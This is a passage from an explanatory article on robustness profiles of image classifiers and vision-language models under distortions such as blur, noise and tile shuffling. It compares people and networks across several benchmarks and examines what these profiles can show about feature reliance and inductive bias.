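# Robustness profiles across image distortions and the inductive biases of vision models

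## What is a robustness profile, and what is it said to reveal?

A robustness profile records how accurately a person or computer program recognises images after researchers have degraded them in several ways, such as by blurring them, adding noise, or cutting them into tiles and shuffling the tiles. Nearly every system becomes less accurate as the images get worse, but the size of the drop depends on the type of distortion. For example, one network handles blur well but fails under noise, while another loses the most accuracy when contrast is reduced. Some researchers in computer vision and cognitive science treat these differences as evidence of how a system recognises things, and in particular of whether machines use the same visual information as people.

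Most of this work studies image classification, in which a model chooses a picture's category from a fixed list. The best-known list has 1,000 categories and comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the conventional training method, which adjusts a network's numerical weights until the network assigns high probability to the correct label.

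A convolutional neural network (CNN) builds its representation of an image from small filters that each respond to a few neighbouring pixels. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so the region that influences a given unit grows with depth but stays centred on one spot. ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, is often tested. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the vision transformer (ViT) to image classification. A ViT cuts the image into patches, treats them as a sequence, like the words of a sentence, and relates every patch to every other.

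A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images paired with text instead of from category labels. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Training pulls the numerical codes of matching images and texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each category, and CLIP picks the sentence whose code is closest to the image's. Without training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP reaches 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained on them, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026). CLIP's image encoder can be either a CNN or a ViT, according to *Generative Models* (2026). The term "VLM" therefore describes how a model is trained more than its architecture, which matters when comparing the profiles of "CNNs, ViTs and VLMs".

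### Distortions, severities and retained accuracy

A distortion family is one way of degrading images, such as blur or added noise. Most families come in several severities. A contrast series, for instance, might reduce images to 50, 30, 15 and then 1 percent of their original contrast. Some families, such as conversion to greyscale, have only one severity.

Raw accuracy on distorted images is awkward to compare between systems that start from different levels, so researchers often report retained accuracy. If $A_0$ is a system's accuracy on the undistorted images and $A_{d,s}$ its accuracy under distortion family $d$ at severity $s$, then

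$$R_{d,s} = \frac{A_{d,s}}{A_0}.$$

A robustness profile is the list of these values, or of the raw accuracies, across families and severities.

For example, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories, both intact and in four degraded versions. One ResNet-50, trained with a basic recipe, got 95.4 percent of the intact photographs right. This figure is high partly because the researchers had mostly picked images that another ResNet-50 classified with great confidence. After they cut each photograph into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, the network kept 28 percent of that accuracy, recognising about 26 images in every 100. The table gives its full profile next to that of a second ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe.

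| Distortion | Retained accuracy, basic recipe | Retained accuracy, modern recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles shuffled, 3×3 grid | 83% | 94% |
| Tiles shuffled, 6×6 grid | 28% | 62% |
| Smoothing that spares edges | 80% | 87% |
| Greyscale | 92% | 95% |

Dividing by intact accuracy is one convention among several. Random guessing scores higher on a task with 8 categories than on one with 1,000, so Burgert and colleagues rescale scores when they compare datasets, setting chance accuracy to 0 and intact accuracy to 1. Other researchers divide a network's error rate by that of a reference network. The choice of convention can change which of two systems looks more robust.

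### The claim

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put the case for reading features off profiles in general terms. They compared 31 CNNs, ViTs and VLMs with human volunteers on *modelvshuman*, a public benchmark of photographs from 16 categories, using 14 of its sets of altered images. They call the pattern of errors across distortion types a "behavioral signature" of the way a system processes information. (Their "error profile" is broader than a robustness profile, because it also covers which images a system gets wrong and what it mistakes them for.)

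From this they derive a rule with two parts. If a model is more sensitive than people to some distortion, that "suggests that the model relies more heavily on features that this distortion disrupts". If the model is more resilient than people, "it exploits features that humans do not use or weigh less heavily". The second claim is worded more firmly, although it looks harder to support, since a network might withstand noise simply because its training images contained noise.

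On the six-by-six grid of shuffled photographs, people retained 76 percent of their accuracy, against 28 percent for the basic ResNet-50, so by this rule the network would rely more than people on whatever the shuffling breaks up. Burgert and colleagues call this local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. But Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, cite earlier work in which CNNs lost rather little from a grid scrambling that made images nearly unrecognisable to people. By the same rule, those CNNs use something that people neglect, such as local texture. The same kind of distortion thus leads to opposite conclusions about CNNs, presumably because the experiments scrambled the images and scored the answers differently.

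The inference holds only if the distortion removes an identifiable kind of information, removes the same kind for people and for networks, and lowers accuracy through that removal rather than through something it adds. Burgert and colleagues concede that their own method may not meet the last condition, since shuffling tiles also creates block edges that natural photographs don't contain, and those edges alone may cause a network to make errors.

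Other researchers reason in the same way as Xu and colleagues. *Comparative Vision Science*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a research group's use of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, meaning images unlike those a system is used to, to find out which rules and features machines rely on. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes explaining robustness by model bias, especially a bias towards texture or shape, as a major line of research, but adds that large-scale evaluations have contradicted several assumptions behind this work.

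### Feature reliance, cue preference and inductive bias

Xu and colleagues write that a model's decline in performance under distortion can reveal its "inductive biases – the visual features they exploit for recognition". Inductive biases and the features a model exploits are different things, and a third is often confused with them.

Feature reliance is how much a system's recognition of ordinary images depends on a given kind of visual information, such as colour. The natural way to measure it is to remove that information and count the extra errors.

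A network's cue preference is the kind of information it follows when two kinds point to different categories. The usual test uses images that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a knife covered in elephant skin, to see whether the network answers "knife" or "elephant". Hermann, Chen and Kornblith report that a standard ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7 percent of such images and the texture on 48.4 percent. The usual score, shape bias, is the share of these shape and texture answers that name the shape, here 19.5 percent. It leaves out the 40 percent of images on which the network named neither. A network can also prefer a cue without needing it. Burgert and colleagues argue that a network may follow a cue in these artificial images because it is more conspicuous there, but depend on something else to recognize ordinary photographs.

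Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its training data equally well. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the functions that a learning algorithm tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data. Some of it comes from the architecture. Convolution, for example, builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones, and *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) finds a weaker form of this assumption in ViTs, because they group pixels into patches. The training objective and the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, also contribute. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network from the same starting weights with three optimisers on a series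 of digit-recognition tasks. The network trained with Shampoo developed a more compact internal representation than the other two and forgot less of the earlier tasks.

A little notation shows why a single trained network can reveal its feature reliance but not its inductive bias. Let $L$ stand for the learner (architecture, objective, optimiser) and $D$ for the training data. Training produces a network

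$$f = L(D).$$

Feature reliance is a property of $f$, so anyone with a copy of $f$ can measure it by comparing errors on intact and altered images, without knowing anything about its training. Inductive bias is a property of $L$, and $f$ shows what $L$ does with only one dataset. If $f$ fails whenever fine detail disappears, the architecture may favour fine detail, or the labels in $D$ (dozens of dog breeds, say) may be almost impossible to learn without it. Either cause can produce the same network, and no test on that network can show which one did.

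The two ResNet-50s in the table share an architecture and have 25.6 million weights each, yet one retains 28 percent of its accuracy on finely shuffled images and the other retains 62 percent. Burgert and colleagues tentatively attribute the improvement to stronger regularisation (penalties and randomness that discourage overfitting), more varied alterations of the training images and longer training.

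Even heavy reliance on a feature need not be a bias. If a feature predicts the label well in the training data, an ideal learner would use it too. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore define bias as a difference:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}},$$

where the second term is the reliance of the statistically best classifier for the same data. They could compute that term because they generated the data themselves, controlling both how well each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. When two features each predicted the label 90 percent of the time, the networks favoured the one that was easier to extract, and with a large enough advantage in ease they favoured it even when it predicted worse. For natural photographs nobody knows the best classifier, so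 the subtraction is not available and a high reliance score is ambiguous.

Evidence about $L$ has to come from running the learner more than once. Vafa and colleagues repeatedly fit a model to small artificial datasets and examine what the resulting functions have in common. One of their cases shows that good performance on a single task can be misleading. A transformer predicted the orbits of planets accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed from one slice of the data to another.

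Another approach is to keep the architecture and change the training task. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained two CNNs on images with conflicting shape and texture, once with shape as the correct answer and once with texture. Because the networks learned shape at least as easily as texture, the researchers concluded that the texture preference of ImageNet-trained CNNs comes from training on ImageNet and not from the inductive biases of CNNs.

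Comparing different learners can also reveal inductive bias, provided that training is held constant. Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, train CNNs, ViTs and a third architecture from scratch before comparing what they learn. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) includes the reverse check, comparing seven CLIP models that share an architecture and objective and differ only in their training data. By contrast, the main analysis in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) covers three ordinary CNNs and three robustness training regimes, so part of what it presents as inductive bias is a deliberate difference in training.

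The comparison by Xu and colleagues has the same weakness. Their CNNs and most of their ViTs were trained on ImageNet, whereas their VLMs were trained on captioned images, so the VLMs differ from the other models in both training objective and data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the similarities they found within model families come from architecture alone or also from training.

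### The inference in use: diseased mango leaves

Applied studies draw the same kind of conclusion, often in passing. In *From Code to Field*, de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) tested five CNNs that diagnose diseases from photographs of mango leaves. The networks had trained only on clean photographs. The researchers applied 19 distortions at five severities to 4,000 photographs in eight classes (seven diseases, plus healthy leaves), producing 95 degraded copies of the collection. For each network, they ranked the distortions from least to most damaging by F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

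LCNN, a lightweight network designed for mango leaves, performed best overall. Averaged over severities, it scored 0.99 on pixelated images and 0.98 on elastically warped ones. De Andrade and colleagues infer from its steady results on these two distortions that it has a strong ability to capture "shape-based features".

LCNN's worst scores count against this reading. They came under reduced contrast (0.23), fog (0.33) and altered colour saturation (0.46), which change colours or brightness but leave the leaf's outline largely in place. Pixelation and warping coarsen or bend contours but largely keep the colours. By Xu and colleagues' logic, this profile points to colour at least as much as to shape, and colour is a plausible cue for diseases such as sooty mould and powdery mildew. Nobody has tested the colour explanation on LCNN either. The study had no human observers, so it cannot show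 whether LCNN depends on any feature more than people do.

De Andrade and colleagues infer "architecture-specific biases" from differences in which distortion harmed each network most: impulse noise (stray black and white pixels) or shot noise for the two ResNets, impulse noise for Xception, and contrast for LCNN. But the networks also differed in training, since four of the five started from weights already trained on ImageNet and LCNN started from scratch. The two ResNets also misclassified about three in ten clean leaves, while the other three networks missed about 2 percent or fewer, probably more because of how the ResNets were trained than because of their design. De Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that they report no statistical tests. Their ranking can still help someone choose a network for a phone app that farmers will use in fog or poor light, because that choice depends on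 which network keeps working, not on which features it uses.

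## How do the profiles of people and networks differ?

Researchers have to give people and networks the same test before they can claim that a network depends on some feature more than people do. ImageNet's categories make this difficult, because over a hundred of the 1,000 are dog breeds, whereas most people who see a German shepherd say "dog". People can also study a picture for as long as they like, while a standard network processes it in a single pass. Much of the human data in this field comes from a laboratory test designed to address both problems.

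### The laboratory test

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) uses 16 everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane) and six household objects (knife, bottle, oven, chair, clock and keyboard). Each trial begins with a small square in the middle of the screen. A photograph then appears for 200 milliseconds, and a patch of noise covers the same spot for another 200 milliseconds. The participant then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and has to guess if unsure. Participants failed to click in 1.91 percent of trials, which were counted as errors.

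The brief exposure and the noise mask are meant to limit feedback in the brain, where later stages of visual processing can send signals back to earlier ones. Standard networks have no such feedback. The human scores therefore reflect a single glance, and people might do better with a longer look.

The networks need no retraining for this test. WordNet, a database that records which words name kinds of other things, links ImageNet's fine classes to the 16 categories, and the researchers ignore classes that fit none of them. If $p_c$ is the probability that a network assigns to ImageNet class $c$, and $S_k$ is the set of classes belonging to category $k$, the network's answer is

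$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \sum_{c \in S_k} p_c.$$

When class probabilities are added up by category, a network that spread its probability evenly over all classes would answer "dog", because so many of the classes are dogs. Random guessing among the 16 icons gives 6.25 percent accuracy.

### Three CNNs in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues used this test in twelve experiments, each on one distortion family, and collected 82,880 trials. Five or six people took part in each experiment, except the one on greyscale, which had three. One of the regular participants was an author of the paper. Experiments in the psychology of perception normally use few people and many trials per person. For most distortions, each participant classified 160 photographs at each of eight severities.

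The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all CNNs trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They came close to people on greyscale images and on "opponent colours", which replaces each colour with its opposite but keeps its brightness. People did slightly better on low contrast, phase noise (which randomly shifts the waves that make up an image) and power equalisation (which gives every image the same average mix of coarse and fine detail).

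On the remaining seven, people led by a wide margin:

- uniform noise, which adds a random value to every pixel
- low-pass filtering, which is blur
- high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail
- rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees
- three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which scrambles an image by displacing its contents locally

The narrow leads deserve some caution. In the first six experiments, people saw the whole photograph, 256 pixels across, while the networks saw only its central 224. Saving the low-contrast pictures without lossy compression raised people's scores by 2.68 percentage points on average, and the networks also improved. Such differences could plausibly shift a close result, but they are unlikely to account for the large gaps.

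The networks also failed in an odd way. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything, and under phase noise it favoured "dog" and "bird". Geirhos and colleagues measured this narrowing with the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{16} q_k \log_2 q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of answers that name category $k$. Entropy is 4 bits when all 16 categories come up equally often, and 0 when the answer is always the same. People stayed near 4 bits as the images got worse, and the networks fell away from it. How often each category occurs in training does not fully explain the favourites, which also changed from one distortion to another.

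The networks' confidence also did not reliably fall as the images became more distorted. Under uniform noise and the eidolon distortions, their output probabilities became more concentrated again at some of the higher severities. The researchers tried to make a ResNet-50 spread its answers as evenly as people do by sampling each answer from its probabilities instead of choosing the most probable one. At a moderate noise level, this reduced its accuracy to below 10 percent, compared with 75 percent for people.

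ResNet-152's tendency to answer "bottle" for almost every noisy image makes it harder to infer from a robustness profile which features a network uses. If noise only hid the features that ResNet-152 needs, its answers should be spread across categories. The almost constant answer suggests that the noise itself activated the network's bottle category, so at least part of the lost accuracy came from what the distortion added.

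### Earlier evidence of agreement

Two years earlier, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) had found much more agreement between people and networks in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation*. They used rendered 3D models of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals rather than degraded photographs. They pasted the objects onto unrelated natural backgrounds and varied each object's size, position, rotation in the picture plane and rotation in depth (which turns a different side toward the viewer). In ten experiments, 89 people classified these pictures, each shown for 25 milliseconds or less and followed by a blank screen and a noise mask.

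For people, rotation in depth was by far the hardest variation, followed by size, rotation in the plane, and position. On natural backgrounds at the highest level of variation, people scored about 20 points higher when the researchers left out rotation in depth and kept the other three. Broadly the same variations were hard for two CNNs, an 8-layer network and the 19-layer VGG-19. Their accuracies correlated significantly with those of people across conditions, although both networks were more accurate than people. When only one property varied, the networks' accuracy was nearly perfect.

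Kheradpisheh and colleagues also compared whole profiles, using a similarity measure that depends only on the pattern and not on overall accuracy. The networks' profiles became less similar to people's as variation increased, but the difference was not much larger than the difference between one person and another.

This seems to contradict the 2018 results, most directly on rotation. In the earlier study, people and networks both coped fairly well with rotation in the plane, but in the 2018 experiments their performance on rotated images differed widely. The most likely explanation is a difference in training. Kheradpisheh and colleagues took the networks' internal representations and trained a new classifier on 1,200 pictures that varied in the same way as the test pictures, so it had already learned from rotated objects. The 2018 networks had only their ordinary ImageNet training. The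 earlier task also had 4 categories instead of 16, and it moved objects around without blurring them or adding noise.

Agreement between people and networks on which variations are hard is also weak evidence that they use the same features. An object that shrinks occupies fewer pixels, and one that turns away may hide its most informative parts, for people and networks alike. Kheradpisheh and colleagues similarly suggest that people struggle with the variations that are computationally harder. They add that their results do not show that networks handle the variations as people do, and they cite earlier work in which changes too small for people to notice greatly reduced a network's accuracy.

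### The networks catch up

By 2021, people had lost most of their wide lead over networks. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues assembled 85,120 trials from 90 participants on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets used the 2018 distortions. The researchers collected new human data for these, this time cropping the pictures so that people and networks saw the same thing. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylised images (photographs repainted in the texture of a painting) and images in which shape and texture conflict. These data became *modelvshuman*, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues later reanalysed.

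The 52 models differed in training objective, architecture and training set size. Eight had trained without labels, five had trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to their input, and CLIP had trained on captions. The models included five ViTs as well as CNNs, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 940 million images. The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 test sets.

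| Distortion | 2018: three CNNs | 2021: best of 52 models |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, opponent colours | About level | Models ahead |
| Low contrast, phase noise, power equalisation | People slightly ahead | Models ahead |
| Uniform noise, high-pass, rotation, three eidolon versions | People far ahead | Models ahead |
| Low-pass (blur) | People far ahead | People ahead |
| Stylised images | Not tested | Models ahead |
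| Sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, shape-texture conflict | Not tested | People ahead |

People had led by a wide margin on seven distortions, but now they did so only on blur. The size of the training set made the biggest difference, more than the architecture did. Only a large ViT, trained on 14 million images, and Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million, beat people on average across all 17 sets. Both had far more training data than ImageNet's usual million images. Most of the other models still trailed people. Networks trained against inputs designed to mislead them became more fragile, and turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

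Average accuracy can hide a good deal, so Geirhos and colleagues also measured how far a model's profile lies from the human one. For model $m$ the distance is

$$A(m) = \operatorname*{mean}_{d}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{h}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{c}\ \bigl(a_{d,c}(h) - a_{d,c}(m)\bigr)^2,$$

where $a_{d,c}$ is the accuracy on image set $d$ at severity $c$. The averages run over the severities of a set, then over the people $h$ tested on it, and finally over all the sets. Because of the square, a model that beats people by 20 points is as far from them as one that trails by 20. Noisy Student had the highest average accuracy of all 52 models, but several less accurate ones lay closer to people. CLIP lay closest.

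The 2021 result favors the networks a little for two reasons. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and Geirhos and colleagues note that they might do better with more time. The models also usually start with higher accuracy on the undistorted photographs, where people score only about 90 percent, judging by the averages that Xu and colleagues give. If a network falls from 99 to 80 percent under some distortion and people fall from 90 to 76, the network is still more accurate, but it has kept 81 percent of its original accuracy while people have kept 84 percent. The headline comparison therefore supports the claim that models are more accurate than people, but not that they are more robust.

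### LAION-C and distortions from outside the web

A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has seen plenty of blurry and noisy ones. For this reason Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, invented six distortions that they judged unlikely to occur even in a web-sized collection:

- *mosaic*, which replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour
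- *glitched*, which shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels
- *vertical lines*, which redraws the picture in short coloured strokes
- *geometric shapes*, which scatters squares, circles and stars over it
- *stickers*, which covers it with patches cut from other photographs
- *luminance checkerboard*, which lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid

Each distortion has five severities. The 16 categories differ somewhat from the older ones and include snakes, fruit and musical instruments. The researchers average a network's probabilities within each category instead of adding them, so that large categories gain no advantage.

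Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the older test. They then had 2 seconds to answer and earned bonuses for high scores. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so each human figure is based on about six people. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over severities, for people and four of the models. EVA02-L is a large ViT that was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of 38 million images, and the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

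| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 |
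| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 |

Like the 2018 networks, the ResNet-50 does worse than the average person on all six distortions. EVA02-L beats the average person on all six and the best person on four. People had plenty of time here and the distortions were new to the models, so neither short exposure nor familiarity can easily explain the result.

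The models' advantage, though, is very large on the checkerboard and geometric shapes and close to nothing on mosaics and glitches. Similar overall scores can also hide different profiles. GPT-4o's score of 54.1 is almost that of the best people, but the model trails the average person on mosaics and glitches and makes up for it on the checkerboard.

Li and colleagues suspect that some of the models' lead comes from cues that people would not think to use. Even the mildest stickers cover about 66 percent of the object, and the strongest cover 92 percent, so a correct answer at the top severity probably relies on the visible background. They also wonder whether filling in hidden patches during training prepares a network for covered objects, but this would not fully explain their results. The large version of BEiT-v2, another ViT trained to fill in hidden patches, scored 43.8 percent on stickers,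 above EVA02-L, but only 11.8 percent on geometric shapes, far below the average person.

Xu and colleagues conclude from the older images that human accuracy varies less than model accuracy from one distortion to the next. On LAION-C the difference is small. The average person's scores span 42 points between the easiest and hardest distortions, and GPT-4o's span 44. The spread depends partly on the severities, which the researchers chose so that either people or a mid-sized ViT would drop to chance at the top level.

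### Where people still lead

People's most durable advantage over models is on blurred images. In the data that Xu and colleagues reanalysed in 2026, models are usually more accurate than people on sharp or barely blurred photographs, but people often do better when the blur is strong. CNNs do especially badly on strong blur. On mosaics, the best person beat every model that Li and colleagues list. Like blur, mosaics keep the coarse layout of colours but remove the original fine detail. On vertical lines, people beat all the models at the highest severity, although EVA02-L leads on average. People also have an advantage on the sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings of 2021, which keep an object's outline and discard most of its surface. The fifth set from that year, the conflict images, is a doubtful case because a right answer presumably means naming the shape, so the human lead partly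 reflects the human preference for shape.

The evidence is thinner for the newest large VLMs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and CLIP and BLIP, the VLMs that Xu and colleagues tested, are older. More recent work mostly measures how far VLMs' scores fall from their own scores on undistorted images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the pictures in two question-answering tests and ran models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much scores dropped. A mild version of glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered scores by about 8 points on average in one of the tests, and the largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric warping. These last two are close to the distortions that the mango-leaf network LCNN withstood best.

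The blur results in *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) fit people's lead over networks. Four open vision-language models answered 92.5 to 94.2 percent of questions correctly on clean inputs. Their accuracy fell slightly under moderate blur and collapsed under heavy blur. The paper's "adverse" scores, between 41 and 60 percent, are less useful here because they combine blur with noise in the documents that the models consulted.

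Two other comparisons from 2026 do include people, but on different tasks. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether viewers can name the distortion, not the object. People recognised over-smoothing from noise removal 83.3 percent of the time, against an average of 26.2 percent for the VLMs. They identified only 6 of 16 examples of white noise, though the figures for individual distortions are rough because each had so few trials. The scores are also weak evidence about object recognition, since a viewer can recognise an object without being able to name the distortion.

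*GestaltBench* (2026) is more relevant because it tests whether a viewer can combine local cues into a larger figure, which mosaics and stickers also require. On the same 60 items, GPT-5.5 scored 18.3 percent, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3 and Qwen3.7-Plus 30.0, while the two people who took that version averaged 66.7. The gap varied by type of item. On the wider set of 120 items, which seven people shared between them, the best VLM scored 88 percent on one family of tasks, compared with a human average of 71, but only 18 percent on another, where people averaged 89. GPT-4o made similar errors on LAION-C. On images with stickers, it tended to describe the stickers, and it labelled a mosaic of a piece of fruit "butterfly" because many of the tiles showed butterflies.

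## What does each distortion take away from an image?

Most of the common distortion families remove several kinds of information at once, and many also add something, as the mosaic added butterfly tiles. The exact way each distortion is made therefore matters when inferring from a robustness profile which features a model uses.

### Images as sums of waves

Several families are easiest to define through spatial frequency. Any greyscale image is a sum of regular light-and-dark stripe patterns, or waves, that differ in direction and fineness. Spatial frequency measures the fineness in cycles per image. A wave with 4 cycles can describe only large areas of light and shade, while waves with 100 cycles carry fur, grain and crisp edges. The Fourier transform turns a picture into one complex number for each wave:

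$$F(u,v) = A(u,v)\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, the amplitude $A$ is the strength of the wave, and the phase $\varphi$ sets the position of its crests. In photographs, amplitude is roughly proportional to $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency, so most of the energy is in the coarse waves. Sharp edges appear where many waves line up, so phase matters for shape.

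| Distortion | Removes | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter (blur) | Fine texture, sharp edges | Coarse layout | Soft gradients in place of edges |
| High-pass filter | Large areas of light and shade, most contrast | Fine edges and grain | An even grey background |
| Uniform noise | Faint and fine detail first | Coarse layout, if the noise is mild | Grain, plus pure black and white pixels at high strength |
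| Contrast reduction | Faint differences, through rounding | Shape and texture, much fainter | Almost nothing |
| Phase scrambling | Positions of edges, and so shapes | The strength of each frequency | Cloudy patterns across the picture |
| Power equalisation | The picture's own balance of coarse and fine | Phases, and so most contours | The average balance of other pictures |
| Eidolon | Exact positions of the parts | Local structure, in one version | Displaced fragments and false contours |
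| Greyscale | Hue and saturation | Brightness, and so shape and most texture | Nothing |
| Stylisation | The object's own texture and colours | Its overall shape | The brushwork and colours of a painting |

### The recipes

In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues converted every picture to greyscale before distorting it, except in the two experiments on colour. For uniform noise they also cut the contrast to 30 percent, which left room for the noise. A network's score on mildly noisy pictures therefore reflects the loss of colour and most of the contrast as well as the noise, so the fair baseline is the zero-noise version of the same series, not the original photograph.

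Contrast reduction rescales each pixel value $x$, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$x' = c\,x + \frac{1-c}{2},$$

where $c$ is the remaining contrast. In principle this removes nothing, because anyone who knows $c$ can reverse it. But ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, and at 1 percent contrast a whole photograph has to fit into about four of them.

Uniform noise adds a random value between $-w$ and $w$ to each pixel, and the program clips any result outside the range from black to white. Clipping affects no pixels up to $w = 0.35$, 17.2 percent at 0.6, and 44.4 percent at 0.9. The strongest setting thus produces a different kind of picture, full of black and white dots.

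A training experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives further evidence that noise does more than hide detail. They trained a ResNet-50 on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and tested it on uniform noise. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people and presumably hide much the same detail, yet the network scored at chance. Networks trained on every distortion except one kind of noise got only 11 to 14 percent right on that kind, while a network trained on it got more than 70 percent. Enough of the object was therefore still visible, and the unfamiliar grain must account for much of the failure.

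To make a high-pass image, the researchers subtracted a blurred copy from the picture and added back an average grey. At the strongest settings the result is close to a blank grey square, so this distortion also severely reduces contrast. Networks may still be able to classify such pictures. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures that kept only fine detail, nearly invisible to people, exceeded 50 percent accuracy. Networks trained on pictures blurred into blobs of colour exceeded 30 percent. If people fail on a high-pass image and a network does not, the reason may be that people cannot see what is left.

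Phase scrambling shifts each wave in an image by a random angle of up to $w$ degrees in either direction and keeps all amplitudes. When $w$ is 180, the waves' original positions are lost. Power equalisation keeps the phases and gives every image the average amplitudes of the whole test set. The amplitudes in photographs fall off with frequency at roughly the same $1/f$ rate, so power equalisation should usually change an image only mildly.

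The eidolon distortion has a setting called reach, which controls how far it displaces the contents of an image, and another called coherence. At full coherence (version I), the overall layout breaks up but small areas stay intact. At zero coherence (version III), the small areas break up too. Averaging over the three versions therefore combines results for images that have lost different kinds of structure.

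Stylisation is the most complicated of the nine distortions. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a random painting from a collection of 79,434. To check that this removes local texture, they trained a CNN that uses only patches 9 pixels wide and cannot use their arrangement. Its top five predictions included the right label for 70.0 percent of images when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, and for 10.0 percent when it was trained and tested on the stylised version.

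Retraining also gives a rough estimate of how much of a network's drop in accuracy comes from missing information. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had a top-five accuracy of 92.9 percent on them and 16.4 percent on the repainted ones. The same architecture trained on repainted pictures scored 79.0 percent on them, so at least that much usable information survives. Missing information explains at most about 14 of the 76 points that the first network lost. The other 62 or so depend on what that network had learned. It may have relied on the missing texture, or the brushwork may have misled it, but we can't tell which from its accuracy. Paintings also seem to add fine detail. The network trained on repainted pictures handled almost every other distortion better than the ordinary one but did worse on blur, and the researchers suggest that paintings contain too much high-frequency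 content.

### Testing one frequency at a time

If distortions differ mainly in which frequencies they damage, a network's sensitivity to each frequency should explain its robustness profile. Yin and colleagues tested this with Fourier error maps. They take a single wave $U_{i,j}$, scaled to unit size, and add it to a test picture $X$:

$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

The number $v$ sets the wave's strength, and $r$ is randomly $1$ or $-1$. Each wave has one cell in the map, coloured by the network's error rate over many pictures altered with that wave. The lowest frequencies are in the middle of the map, and higher ones are further out.

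The maps cover ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Networks with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on pictures with added Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the very lowest. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, had a similar effect.

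The reason lies in how noise and photographs spread their energy. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, compare the two through a signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency $r$:

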